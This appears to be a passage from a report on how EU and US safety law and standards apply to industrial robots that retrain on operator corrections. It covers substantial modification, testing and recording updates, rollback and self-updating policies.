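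The Regulation also requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Learning from corrections depends on this kind of monitoring, which people do badly. A manufacturer that relies on an operator to spot every mistake would therefore have trouble justifying the design, even if the operator has an emergency stop, because emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards under the Regulation.

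### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with learning more directly, in three provisions for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This feedback loop could occur if a robot trains on its own runs and a supervisor has wrongly marked some of them as successes. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

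*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules and largely removed machinery from their direct scope. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
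| Matching AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | – | By 2 August 2028 |

For machinery, the European Commission now has to write the AI Act's main technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle not need a second assessment under the AI Act, but that the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

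The Commission's list of requirements to carry over includes human oversight and feedback loops but omits Article 43, which exempts changes determined in advance. The Machinery Regulation similarly exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but its definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A manufacturer could write "the robot will improve through use" and claim to have foreseen almost any change. An authority would have good reason to reject that claim, because the risk assessment must cover the foreseeable hazards of the intended learning, and a plan this vague gives nothing to assess.

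Many learning robots may never count as high-risk. The AI Act's high-risk category covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A policy that inserts plugs in a cell with conventional safety functions probably falls outside this category. The omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety function" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks, and its introductory text excludes systems meant only for automation or convenience.

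Trade unions object to the gap before 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. No record exists from which the driver or a safety representative could work out why. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will close part of this gap by requiring a self-evolving braking system to record its safety decisions. But the records serve only to prove conformity when an authority asks for them, and the Regulation gives the driver no right to see them.

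### ISO 10218 and the United States

The laws leave most engineering details to standards. In February 2025, a new edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers complete applications and cells. The new edition states more explicitly how reliable safety functions must be, adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because the same arm may be safe carrying a sponge but dangerous carrying a knife.

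That reasoning suits learning robots, since a new checkpoint can change the application while the arm stays the same. But the standard has no procedure for deciding whether a newly trained policy is good enough. The standard helps mainly by separating the safety functions from the program that does the task. If a safety-rated controller limits speed, force and reach, those limits hold for every checkpoint.

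ISO 10218 also affects how people give corrections. Someone who moves a robot from inside the guarded area normally needs an enabling switch, which stops the arm if the person lets go or grips too hard, and the arm must move no faster than 250 mm per second. An ordinary 3D mouse has no such switch, so the operator has to stay outside the guarded area, use a separate switch, or work in a cell designed for close contact.

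The standard is voluntary. In the EU, manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally listed for the purpose, can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. In August 2026, EUROGIP noted that no such standard for AI existed yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until one does, manufacturers can use standards listed under the AI Act.

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. No federal agency approves industrial robots before sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. OSHA relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting off their power during maintenance, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The American standard R15.06, revised in 2025, adopts ISO 10218. It is also voluntary, but after an accident OSHA can cite it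 as evidence that the industry knew of a hazard. An American factory that loads a new checkpoint remains responsible as an employer but does not become a manufacturer in the European sense. It does not have to show the update to anyone outside the company first.

### Fifteen corrected episodes and a new checkpoint

Suppose a factory in the EU has a two-armed robot in February 2027 that plugs adapters into power strips. An integrator, a company that assembles robot cells, built the cell and declared that it met legal requirements. A separate safety controller, which does not learn, limits the arms' speed and reach and stops them if anyone opens the gate. The robot often fails at one end of the table, so an operator corrects it during 15 episodes. An engineer trains the steering network on those episodes and loads the new checkpoint.

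Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, this is a substantial modification only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

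Loading the checkpoint meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the integrator planned for learning from corrections. The third may be met, for instance if the operator taught the robot to press harder. But the fourth is usually not met, because a well-designed fence and safety controller already account for any movement the arms can make within their limits. The new checkpoint is therefore probably not a substantial modification.

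The answer could change if the factory used corrections to teach the robot to also handle glass tubes. If the integrator had not planned for glass and the risk assessment now required a door that stops the arms when it opens, the safety controller would need a new input, and all four conditions would be met. A fixed plastic screen that protected people equally well would not meet the fourth condition, because it needs no connection to the controller.

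Under this definition, an update can make a robot more dangerous without counting as substantial. Even then, a separate EU directive on work equipment requires employers to keep machines safe and to have competent people inspect them after modifications that could endanger safety. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry association FME, stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation, and sets out the duties of employers and owners as well as manufacturers.

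Borderline cases are hard to judge because official guidance came late. According to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, the Commission's guide to the Regulation was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, with draft chapters available earlier. The German engineering company said the new Regulation had no official thresholds and recommended continuing to use the German labour ministry's paper on substantial modification, which interprets the old directive.

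The table shows who is responsible in four versions of the case.

| Change | Substantial? | Who is responsible | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator planned the update and set limits and tests for it | No | Integrator for the design and the plan, factory for following it | The planned tests |
| Unplanned update, existing safeguards still sufficient | Probably not | Factory, as employer | The factory's own risk assessment |
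| Unplanned work with glass that needs a door connected to the safety controller | Yes | Factory, as the new manufacturer | Full assessment by the factory, new declaration and CE marking |
| Unplanned retraining of a self-evolving person detector that meets all four conditions | Yes | Factory, as the new manufacturer | Assessment with a notified body |

A factory that becomes the manufacturer must declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine meets the requirements. If the robot is part of a production line and the change affects only that robot's safety, the duty doesn't extend to the rest of the line. Microsoft would probably not be the manufacturer in any of the four versions, since it supplied a general model, not the machine or a safety component.

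### Testing, recording and undoing the update

The Regulation does not specify how many times to test a new policy. For this cell, the engineer should test the corrected positions, the ordinary positions and the robot's other tasks. The engineer should also check separately that nobody changed the safety functions along with the policy. This is easy on some robots. For example, Universal Robots controllers display a short checksum of the safety settings, which should be the same before and after the update.

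A small test can reject good updates and accept bad ones. Suppose the old policy succeeded in 95% of attempts at an ordinary task. The table gives the chance that the new policy passes each of two possible tests, assuming independent attempts.

| True success rate after the update | At most 2 failures in 30 attempts | At most 21 failures in 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 81% | 95% |
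| 90% (twice as many failures) | 41% | 5% |
| 80% (four times as many failures) | 4% | Almost 0% |

The short test catches disastrous updates, but it passes two in five of those that double the failure rate and blocks about one in five harmless ones. The long test makes far fewer errors of both kinds but takes about two and a half hours. Because it measures task success, it would still reveal little about rare accidents, which is another reason to rely on the safety controller to protect people.

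The machine has to be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely, and it has to collect evidence of any change to its software. A useful update record would also identify the old and new checkpoints, the 15 episodes, the operator, the test results and the person who approved the release. If the robot damaged something a month later, an investigator could then repeat the test with both versions.

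The engineer can undo the update by reloading the old checkpoint, or by switching off the steering network if the robot ran without one before. The old version should stay on the robot's own computer so that the engineer can restore it even if the network connection fails. Undoing the update does not remove the bad episodes from the training data, and unless someone deletes them, the next round of training will teach the robot the same mistake again. The old test results apply only if the cell is still the same. If the factory has changed its sockets since those tests, the old checkpoint needs testing again.

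### If the robot updates itself

Suppose the same robot trains its steering network after every correction and uses the new weights immediately. Fifteen episodes could then produce 15 versions in an afternoon. Nobody decides to install any of them, so there is no natural moment to ask whether the latest change is substantial.

The manufacturer therefore has to answer that question in advance for every version that learning could produce. It cannot test versions that do not exist yet, but it can assess the limits within which they will operate. For this robot, the plan might allow only the steering network to change, restrict it to plug insertion, and leave speed, force and reach to the safety controller. The plan could also require the robot to return automatically to the last tested checkpoint after two consecutive failures. If learning goes beyond the plan, for instance because operators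 teach the robot a new task, the manufacturer can no longer claim to have foreseen the change.

Keeping a record of every update should be feasible if only the steering network is saved. A steering network like Rho's takes up roughly 22 MB. At 100 updates per working day, five years would produce 125,000 versions, which would take up less than 3 TB and fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Storing the entire model each time would take about 1,300 TB. With every version saved, an investigator could determine which one the robot was running at the time of an accident, but would need other evidence to judge whether it should have been trusted.

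Self-updating is hardest to justify in a safety function. If a person detector learned from its operators' reactions, it might learn to ignore people whom the operators had not acted to protect. The ban on hazardous changes during learning would apply, and the manufacturer would have to convince a notified body that no sequence of corrections could cause such a change. It is much easier to freeze the detector and let only the plug policy learn.

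### Do update tests delay repairs?

Almost everyone who has written rules for learning robots wants some kind of check between training and use, as Bagaria and colleagues advised for Rho. European lawmakers allow learning in safety functions but require assessment by a notified body, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to leave learning out. Ståhl and Romani want protections in legislation as well as in standards, and want those who design, make and deploy the technology to bear responsibility for it, rather than workers.

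The opposing argument is that a robot with a known fault keeps making the same mistake while the repair waits for approval. Microsoft leans toward this view in its marketing for Rho-alpha, which promises adaptation without a retraining cycle. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues more broadly that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real". This criticism concerns the Act in general rather than tests of robot updates, and neither Raposo nor Microsoft has measured how much such tests delay repairs.

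A rough calculation shows how long it is worth delaying an update to test it. Suppose the robot makes 200 attempts a day and the update would reduce its failures from 5% to 1%, preventing eight failures a day. Suppose also that the update has a one in ten chance of spoiling another task, causing 20 extra failures a day for five days before anyone notices. Releasing it untested would then cause an expected ten extra failures. Each day of delay allows eight, so a test that catches every bad update is worthwhile if it takes less than about a day and a quarter. A test of two and a half hours is well within that limit, but six weeks of outside review, or 30 working days, would allow 240 failures to prevent an expected ten.

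The critics therefore have a good case against long outside reviews of ordinary task policies, but the Machinery Regulation requires such reviews only for learned safety functions, where a failure could injure someone. Delay can do harm there too, because if a learned detector fails to recognise people in yellow coats, they remain at risk until it is repaired. In the meantime, the factory can slow the arms down, put up a fence or stop the task, none of which requires the robot to learn anything.

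Approving a plan for updates instead of each update can reduce the delay further. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices, under a law passed in 2022. A manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, updates that follow it do not need a new application. An integrator could write a similar plan for the plug robot that includes the 300-attempt test. The factory could then release a repair on the day it collected the corrections.
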